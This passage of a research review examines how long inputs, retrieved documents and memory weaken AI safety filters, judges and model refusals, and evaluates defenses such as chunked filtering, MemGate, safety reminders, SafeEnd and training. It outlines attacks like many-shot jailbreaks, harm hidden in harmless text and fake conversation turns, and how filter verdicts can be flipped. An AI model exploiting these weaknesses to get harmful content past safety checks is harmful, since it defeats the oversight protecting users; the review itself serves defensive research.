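She et al., whose results for filters that screen answers appeared earlier, also tested filters that screen questions. Adding five Wikipedia documents to each of 6,795 harmful questions changed an average of 10.9% of the filters' verdicts, and 72% of these changes were from right to wrong. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 3% to 24% across filters and was highest for Llama Guard 4.

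With harmless questions, about 14% of verdicts changed, but only a third of those changes were mistakes. Encyclopedia text seems to make a filter more likely to answer "safe", which corrects false alarms on harmless questions but makes it miss harm in harmful ones. A test that used only harmless questions would therefore make the documents look helpful.

Adding one document caused most of the changes in verdicts, and adding more had little further effect. Switching retrievers altered how many verdicts changed but didn't remove the problem. Telling the filters to ignore the documents reduced the number of changes in several cases, but for four of the five question filters, it increased the share of changes that were mistakes. Giving GPT-OSS-120B more time to reason reduced changed verdicts by only 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 on answers.

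Hiding the documents from the judge has a drawback too, because the judge may then label an acceptable answer unsafe. For example, if a document describes cyberattacks and a user asks how to defend against them, the answer may have to repeat the attack methods.

Lu, Cheng and colleagues designed the LongSafety benchmark's judging system to give the final judge the relevant context without the full document. The system uses three copies of GPT-4o mini. The first reads the request and describes what safe and unsafe responses would look like. The second summarizes the document with the request in mind. The third reads the request, the response and the first two models' notes, then judges the response.

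| Judge | Accuracy on 500 labeled answers |
|---|---|
| Three-part judge | 92.0% |
| Three-part judge without the summary | 89.6% |
| ShieldLM-14B | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 86.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 83.6% |

The gain over GPT-4o mini alone is about 30 answers. The summary accounts for about 12 of them, few enough that chance could explain part of the difference. The full results also imply that Llama Guard 3 mostly missed harm, while GPT-4o more often flagged safe answers. Two judges with almost the same accuracy would therefore give quite different safety scores.

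The short version of the benchmark had no document to summarize, so the researchers left out the summarizer. The two versions therefore differed in their judge as well as in how many answers had to be safe, which is another reason to be cautious about the 33-point gap between GPT-4o's long and short scores.

### Harm hidden in long inputs

A filter that reads long inputs also has to find the harmful part. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three small open models numbered lists of sentences and asked which sentences were toxic, offensive or hateful. Most of the lists were 600 to 6,000 tokens long. When the researchers added harmless sentences to a fixed number of harmful ones, the models found fewer of the harmful ones. The models generally did best when the harmful sentences came at the beginning, and they caught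 explicit abuse more reliably than implied abuse.

Overall performance was best when about a quarter of the list was harmful. When half was harmful, the models found more of the harmful sentences but also wrongly flagged more of the harmless ones. They often estimated the harmful share of a list closely even when they picked the wrong sentences, so, as with ShieldGemma's financial results, the total was more accurate than the individual verdicts. The lists were random collections of social media posts, so the results may not carry over exactly to connected documents.

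In *LongGuard*, adding harmless text cut the filters' detection of harmful samples by about 50 percentage points, but Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on safe content fell by only 1.3 points. If 10% of inputs were unsafe, a filter with the average detection rates and no false alarms would flag 7.6% of inputs at 256 words and 2.5% at about 33,000 words. A product could therefore seem to become safer as its inputs grew longer, even if it had not improved.

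Chen and colleagues also measured how six of the filters used attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens as it produces the next one. When classifying a long input, the filters gave the harmful passage a third to a fifth of the attention they gave it in a short one. Showing the filters only the harmful passage raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%. Showing them an equal amount of the surrounding text instead lowered detection to 24.0%, so shortening an input helps only if the harmful part remains.

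### Checking a long input in pieces

Chen and colleagues propose two fixes that do not require retraining. The first splits an input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checks each one, and flags the whole input if any piece looks unsafe. The second adjusts the few parts of the filter's attention that respond most strongly to harmful passages. In both, software chooses the settings based on the input's length and whether it is a prompt or an answer. Both also keep any unsafe verdict from the ordinary filter.

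| Test, averaged over six filters | Ordinary filter | Checking in pieces | Adjusted attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful samples in Wikipedia text (F1) | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Attacks with many harmful examples (share caught) | 73.6 | 100.0 | 79.8 |
| Attacks hidden in harmless text (share caught) | 65.0 | 81.3 | 75.2 |
| Long answers, first set (F1) | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
| Long answers, second set (F1) | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |

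Checking inputs in pieces raised scores by an average of 21.8 points, and adjusting attention raised them by 12.6, though checking in pieces requires more computing. Two of Nvidia's Nemotron filters gained about 40 points from checking in pieces, while PolyGuard, already a strong filter, gained nothing. YuFeng-XGuard had caught only 10.6% of the attacks with many examples because 88.1% of its outputs couldn't be read as verdicts. The examples had diverted it from its task, so a filter can be led to imitate examples in its input, just as the model it protects can. Checking in pieces raised YuFeng-XGuard's score to 100%.

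More pieces also mean more chances for a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless input of N pieces is:

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

An input of 32,768 words makes 64 pieces of 512 words, so if f were 1%, the filter would wrongly flag 47% of such inputs. The main tests probably understate this problem, because Chen and colleagues had removed any Wikipedia text that their screening filters flagged as unsafe. The two attack tests contain no safe inputs, so even a filter that flagged everything would score 100% on them. However, checking in pieces raised F1, which penalizes false alarms, by 12 to 24 points when the surrounding text was chats, computer code or Chinese. Crime reports or medical records would be a harder test.

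A filter that checks text in pieces also can't detect harm that no single piece contains. It might easily miss Fu and colleagues' requests, whose aims a model had to infer from several scattered facts.

### What a judge's errors do to a measured rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to calculate the effect of these errors. They write about correct and incorrect answers, but the same formula works for harm:

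m = s × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Here θ is the true rate of harmful answers, s is the share of harmful answers the judge catches, f is the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, and m is the rate it reports.

If s and f are the same with and without documents, the judge will usually understate the effect of documents but get its direction right. If they differ, even the direction can be wrong. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful in both conditions, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If it catches 90% of the harmful answers without documents but only 70% when it has to read the documents too, the measured rates of harmful answers will be 9.9% and 7.9%, so the documents will seem to have made the model safer.

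A judge's false alarms can make documents seem to increase harm more than they do. Without documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused almost all of An and colleagues' questions, and a judge will rarely flag a flat refusal as harmful. With documents, safe answers may discuss crimes in detail, which makes false alarms more likely. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.7% of these safe answers, that could account for the whole increase in Claude's measured rate of unsafe answers, from 0.3% to 1.0%. Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the judge would have to wrongly flag about 9% of safe answers to produce that increase, which is much less likely.

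If s and f are known, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

θ = (m − f) / (s − f)

If a judge catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and it flags 5% of all answers, then the true rate of harmful answers is 3.8%. Lee and colleagues estimate the judge's catch rate and false-flag rate from a sample of answers that people have also labeled, and include the uncertainty of those estimates in the final margin of error.

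For rare harms, that sample has to be large. By their formula, estimating this judge's false-alarm rate from 100 harmless answers leaves the corrected rate uncertain by about 3.4 points either way. Reducing that uncertainty to half a point would take about 4,600 labeled answers. Many differences between models and conditions in this field are only a few points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that the judge makes the same errors on two models being compared. It also warns that when two scores are close, even a small remaining bias can reverse their order. The same caution applies when comparing one model with and without documents, so each condition needs its own labeled sample.

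When a judge flags very few answers, it may be simpler for people to read all the flagged ones. An and colleagues' judge flagged about 74 of Claude's answers. Reading those would remove the false alarms, but it wouldn't find any harmful answers that the judge had missed.

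## Measures that reduce the loss, and what they achieved

If tests show that an assistant gives too many harmful answers, its developer can intervene at several points between the user's question and the reply. A full trial of any such measure reports both how much harm it prevents and how many harmless requests it interferes with, but few of the trials report both.

### Checking the question

A filter can stop a plainly harmful request before any search takes place. The easiest improvement is to show this filter the question without the retrieved documents. She et al. found that when five harmless Wikipedia documents were added to the input, filters wrongly judged harmful questions safe more often, by about 7 percentage points on average.

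The strictest filters, the two GPT-OSS models, missed the fewest harmful questions but wrongly flagged the most harmless ones. The harmless questions came from test sets of questions designed to look dangerous, so these errors would be rarer in ordinary use.

A question filter is little help with the compliance officer's request for "a plan based on this report", because the words are harmless on their own. To judge the request, the filter would also have to process the report, and extra documents make filters unreliable.

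### Removing documents from the collection

The four conditions in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's benchmark give a rough upper limit on what curation could achieve. On average, the five models correctly answered 66% of harmful questions when given the article containing the answer, and 12% when given only on-topic articles that lacked it.

Finding every Wikipedia article that could help answer a harmful question would be hard. The full benchmark has 987 harmful questions, all answerable from Wikipedia, including 304 about explosives and 135 about cyberattacks. Harm ratings tended to rise most for weapons, drugs, assault, terrorism and cyberattacks, so a company could start with articles on those subjects.

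Curation would help much less with the requests that An and colleagues used, because only 5.3% of their document sets contained a harmful answer. If those sets had led to unsafe responses no more often than the rest, Llama-3-8B's unsafe rate would have fallen only from 9.2% to 7.9%.

Deleting documents also keeps them from people with good reasons to read them. A compliance officer needs fraud reports, for example, so limiting who can retrieve them makes more sense than removing them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser recommend curation alongside filters and safety instructions. They tested none of these measures, but suggest using their benchmark to test them.

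### Filtering what the retriever returns

BehnamGhader and colleagues showed that ranking passages by relevance, as retrievers do, does little to keep harmful ones out. A separate filter can remove these passages before the model reads them, but in Zhan and colleagues' search agent, removing unsafe documents hardly lowered the rate of harmful answers.

Lu, Cheng and colleagues suggest filtering out material on harmful topics and reducing long inputs to their main points. They didn't test either idea, and their results make the second look doubtful for GPT-4o, which was less safe even with only the 500 most relevant words.

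Filtering could also make a model more useful, because harmful passages can lead it to refuse harmless questions. In Maskey and colleagues' tests, Llama refused questions about chemistry most often, followed by medicine and law. With the same pattern of contamination, seven passages led to roughly 20% to 25% more refusals than three.

Their remedy leaves the passages in place and changes the model's activations, h, as it writes:

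v = (average h over harmless questions it answered) − (average h over harmless questions it refused)

h ← h + α × v

The number α sets how strongly the steering pushes the model towards answering. The steering cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmless questions from 53.4% to 4.3%, and Qwen1.5-7B's from 4.7% to zero. Maskey and colleagues say that it preserves justified refusals, but their results table covers only harmless questions. A push towards answering could easily weaken refusals of harmful questions too, so the effect on safety is unknown. Maskey and colleagues also used part of the test set to choose the settings that produced the most direct answers.

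### Limiting what memory may influence

*Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stored note similar to the user's message may still be inappropriate to use. For example, a note about a medical condition may share enough words with a work email for the software to retrieve it.

MemGate is a small neural network placed between the memory store and the model. It compares each candidate note with the user's message and weakens the parts of the note's numerical representation that don't suit the task. It requires no changes to the model or the stored notes.

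In tests on OpenClaw, a working personal agent that can use tools, with GPT-4o mini as the model, MemGate cut leakage between unrelated parts of a user's life from 27.0% to 3.5%. It also cut compliance with harmful requests that followed innocent-looking background information from 16.8% to 4.4%. In the paper's wider tests, agents without memory complied 3.1% of the time, so MemGate seems to remove most of the harm that memory adds. The agent's score on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8.

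In *What to Admit and How to Present*, Liu and Ding (2026) tested two sets of rules for deciding which notes an assistant may use. The first judges whole notes, and the second splits them into smaller units before judging them. In a controlled experiment that kept the presentation of the notes the same, stricter admission cut leakage failures by a further 17.5 percentage points. But both sets of rules made the assistant worse at personalizing its answers where that would have helped, and the second missed the targets for improvement and personalization that Liu and Ding had set in advance.

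Like MemGate, their comparison method selected notes according to the user's message, but it made no significant difference to overall failures compared with pasting in every note. MemGate's results may therefore depend on how its developers trained it, or on the tests they used.

A less drastic measure is to keep the notes but organize them, instead of presenting them as one flat list. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports a small reduction in leakage, averaging 8% across seven models. The models used helpful notes at least as well as they did with retrieval-based methods.

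### Labels and safety reminders

A developer can also tell the model how to treat the text it receives. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a system message describing supplied text as untrusted evidence stopped Gemini from copying bad advice, but they didn't test it on direct requests for harmful information.

Lu, Cheng and colleagues took two reminders from earlier work and tested them on harmful requests with long documents. Self-Reminder is an instruction to behave responsibly. Goal Prioritization, the stronger of the two, is an instruction to put safety before helpfulness. The table shows how often each model responded safely.

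| Model | Long input, no reminder | Long input, Self-Reminder | Long input, Goal Prioritization | Short input, Goal Prioritization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.4% | 87.4% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.1% | 76.3% | 90.5% | 97.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 60.2% | 84.4% | 96.2% |

These are very large gains from a few sentences. They suggest the models could recognize most of the requests as harmful but often didn't act on it.

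Lu, Cheng and colleagues stress that a gap between long and short inputs remains. For GPT-4o, their rule that a long case needs two safe answers could explain the whole gap. If long text had no effect and the two answers were independent, GPT-4o would score 0.979 × 0.979, or about 96%, almost exactly its actual score. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 93%, so its actual score of 84.4% probably reflects some real loss from long text.

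Every request in this benchmark is harmful, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Lu, Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether the reminders also make models refuse harmless requests. Reminders also helped less in Yu and colleagues' search agents, where a safety prompt restored only some of the lost refusals.

### One safe example after the question

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, use an example instead of an instruction. Their method, SafeEnd, adds the same short exchange after the user's question in every prompt. In that exchange, someone asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant refuses.

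They tested it on two kinds of context filled with harmful examples and two kinds of escalating conversation, each with two sets of harmful requests. The average rate of harmful answers across these eight tests fell from 76.7% to 2.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 45.2% to 1.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 46.6% to 2.3% for GPT-4o, and from 40.0% to 2.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The safe example's effect depended heavily on its position in the context. In one test, Llama gave harmful answers 63.5% of the time without the example, 58.0% with it at the start, 42.5% in the middle, and 4.2% at the end. An older method that inserts ten safe examples into the prompt lowered the rate only to 55.0%. Hadeliya and colleagues and Takehi and colleagues also got better results when the request appeared or was repeated near the end.

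Chen and colleagues explain the effect by treating examples in the context as a temporary form of training. Each harmful example moves the model's activations for the question, Z(x), a little further from the region associated with refusal, and the safe example pushes them back:

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ(harmful examples) + ΔZ(safe example)

They observed the drift as they added harmful examples. But the formula can't be literally correct for the safe example. Models such as Llama process text from left to right, so an example placed after the question can't change the activations at the question, only what the model computes afterwards. The last text before the model's answer is a refusal, which may be enough to explain the result.

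The model still answers harmless questions, so it isn't simply copying that refusal. Llama's wrongful refusals rose only from 9.0% to 9.2% on XSTest and from 8.0% to 8.4% on OKTest, another set of harmless questions. Qwen's rose from 1.6% to 3.2% on OKTest. Scores on seven tests of general and long-document ability fell by less than one point each, and the added delay was about 0.05 seconds. But XSTest and OKTest use short questions, so they don't measure what happens when a content moderator asks a legitimate question about a long series of harmful exchanges.

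Some of the baselines are also uncertain. Qwen's harmful rate with 32 examples is 39.5% in the main results but 22.0% in a later passage, which gives 39.5% as the rate with 256 examples. SafeEnd's 3.5% would be a large improvement over either figure. The main results rely on one safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, which missed many harmful answers in other studies.

### Training on long safety examples

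Huang and colleagues built about 17,000 training examples, each with a long input and a safe reply. The examples cover eight tasks. In most of them, the text is harmless but the user's question is harmful. In the others, part or all of the text is harmful. They made long inputs for safety questions using methods such as finding documents by keyword, much as a RAG system does.

They trained six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, using at most 8,000 examples per model. For the two models they tracked during training, most of the improvement came within the first 3,200 examples. The table's first three columns give scores on Huang and colleagues' multiple-choice safety test, before and after training, and the last two give average scores on ordinary tasks.

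| Model | Safety, all tasks | Safety, tasks used in training | Safety, new tasks | Ordinary short tasks | Ordinary long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2 → 50.6 | 40.6 → 41.1 | 44.9 → 56.9 | 58.2 → 62.4 | 35.2 → 36.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.8 → 52.2 | 53.9 → 49.6 | 45.3 → 53.9 | 52.1 → 54.0 | 32.1 → 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4 → 66.5 | 59.0 → 62.2 | 46.4 → 69.4 | 60.7 → 65.3 | 33.8 → 38.9 |
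| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.7 → 42.8 | 49.2 → 53.4 | 28.4 → 35.7 | 52.6 → 54.3 | 29.4 → 29.8 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 40.9 → 47.2 | 39.0 → 41.0 | 42.2 → 51.3 | 60.2 → 60.8 | 34.8 → 35.8 |
| InternLM3-8B | 48.4 → 56.3 | 57.8 → 60.3 | 42.2 → 53.7 | 55.4 → 58.5 | 38.6 → 39.9 |

Half of the test's tasks also appear in the training data. Surprisingly, scores rose by an average of 12 points on the new tasks and by only about 1 point on the familiar ones. This is good evidence that the training taught the models something more general than the familiar tasks.

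Ordinary performance didn't suffer overall. The gains on short tasks came mostly from a set of science questions, and Huang and colleagues saw similar gains when they trained on other data, so the long safety examples probably contributed little. Training lowered Llama-3.2-3B's safety score from 52.5 to 43.5 on inputs that were partly harmful. At 128,000 tokens, four times the training length, Qwen2.5-7B kept a 15-point improvement, while Llama-3.1-8B kept only 1.4 points.

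When ordinary long-document training was mixed in, the full examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's safety score from 43.2 to 54.5, and the versions without the long text raised it to 50.4. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern. The versions without the long text produced a little under two-thirds of Llama's gain, so the choice of questions and replies matters at least as much as the length of the input.

The best model still failed to choose a safe reply in about a third of cases. Huang and colleagues didn't measure wrongful refusals on long inputs.

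*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026), motivated partly by RAG and conversational search, argues that the usual reliance on refusals in training ties safety to known attacks and mostly changes the first few words of a reply, such as "I cannot". It proposes training the model in a safe role instead, and reports more robust safety with fewer wrongful refusals. Zhan and colleagues did their safety training while the model was searching. This nearly eliminated one agent's harmful answers, apparently by teaching it to search less.

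### Training and cleaning the input together

Ackerman and Panickssery combined two defenses against long series of bad examples. The first strips user-supplied text of the control tokens that mark real user and assistant turns, so anyone who includes a fake conversation has to use made-up labels. The second trains the model on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations and long series of bad replies that end with a good one. Half of these series mark the turns with the real tokens and half with made-up labels.

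The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B replied appropriately after up to 48 bad examples, averaged over two judge models.

| Test | Neither | Cleaning | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | 55% | 99% | 98% | 97.5% |
| Harmful questions, second set | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, third set | 78.5% | 100% | 96% | 99.5% |
| Insulting the user | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

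Cleaning alone was enough for harmful questions but not for insults, where most of the improvement came from training. Using both gave little visible benefit over the better of the two, because that one alone left almost nothing to fix. In three of the four tests, though, the combination made the bad reply slightly less probable than training alone did.

The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests than before, and it could still learn a new task from examples. However, in long, harmless conversations, judges preferred the original model's replies in 52% to 59% of comparisons and the trained model's in 18% to 23%, apparently because the trained model explained less and used fewer lists. When the judges saw one reply at a time, they rated both models' replies as appropriate about equally often.

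In Chen and colleagues' tests, another safety training method, MUSE, raised Llama's rate of wrongful refusals on XSTest from 9.0% to 28.0%. The harmless conversations in Ackerman and Panickssery's training data may have helped to prevent a similar increase.

Their results come from one small model, tested on inputs of at most 8,192 tokens. They estimate that the trained model would start to fail at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which is well within current models' input limits. They also suspect that cleaning worked partly because a model this small has trouble following made-up labels. A larger model might follow them easily and depend more on training.

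### Checking the answer

A filter on the finished answer can catch harmful material that the model added from its own knowledge, which a filter on documents would miss. But a filter that works well on questions may not work well on answers. She and colleagues compared how steady five filters' verdicts were when retrieved documents were added. GPT-OSS-20B was the second steadiest on questions but the least steady on answers, where the documents changed about 15% of its verdicts. The three Llama Guard models also ranked in the opposite order on answers from their order on questions. How steady a filter was on answers also depended on which model had written them.

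Checking long text in pieces, as *LongGuard* does, catches more harm but creates more chances for false alarms. A final check comes too late for some agents, which may already have fetched a page or sent a message.

### Whether the measures add up

If each measure failed independently, several imperfect ones would together be very effective. With a starting rate of harmful answers r, and three measures that stop shares a, b and c of them, the remaining rate would be:

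r × (1 − a) × (1 − b) × (1 − c)

If r is 20% and three measures each stop 80% of the failures that reach them, 0.16% rem remains, assuming the measures fail independently. They are unlikely to do so. Harmless encyclopedia passages made most of the models tested by An et al. more likely to answer harmful questions, and made the filters tested by She et al. more likely to judge such questions safe. The same documents can therefore weaken both a model's refusals and its filters, unless the filters don't see them. A request that hides its aim well may also get past every measure because none of them detects the aim.

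Wrongful refusals accumulate too. Three measures that each block a different 3% of harmless requests would together block 9%, or less if they block some of the same requests.

Some evidence suggests that different kinds of measures work together. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, organizing an assistant's notes added to the benefit of safety prompts, and Ackerman and Panickssery's two defenses each made up for weaknesses in the other. But each study combined measures against a single problem.

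The trials on working agents covered MemGate on OpenClaw, the safety prompts and reward training in search agents, and the classifier that stops a research agent partway through its work. Huang and colleagues, Ackerman and Panickssery, Maskey and colleagues, and Lu, Cheng and colleagues all gave models prepared text, and Chen and colleagues tested SafeEnd on models rather than finished products. None of these trials combined filters, a curated collection, a reminder and safety training in one product and then measured both harmful answers and wrongful refusals. A company that uses several of these measures would have to run that test itself.
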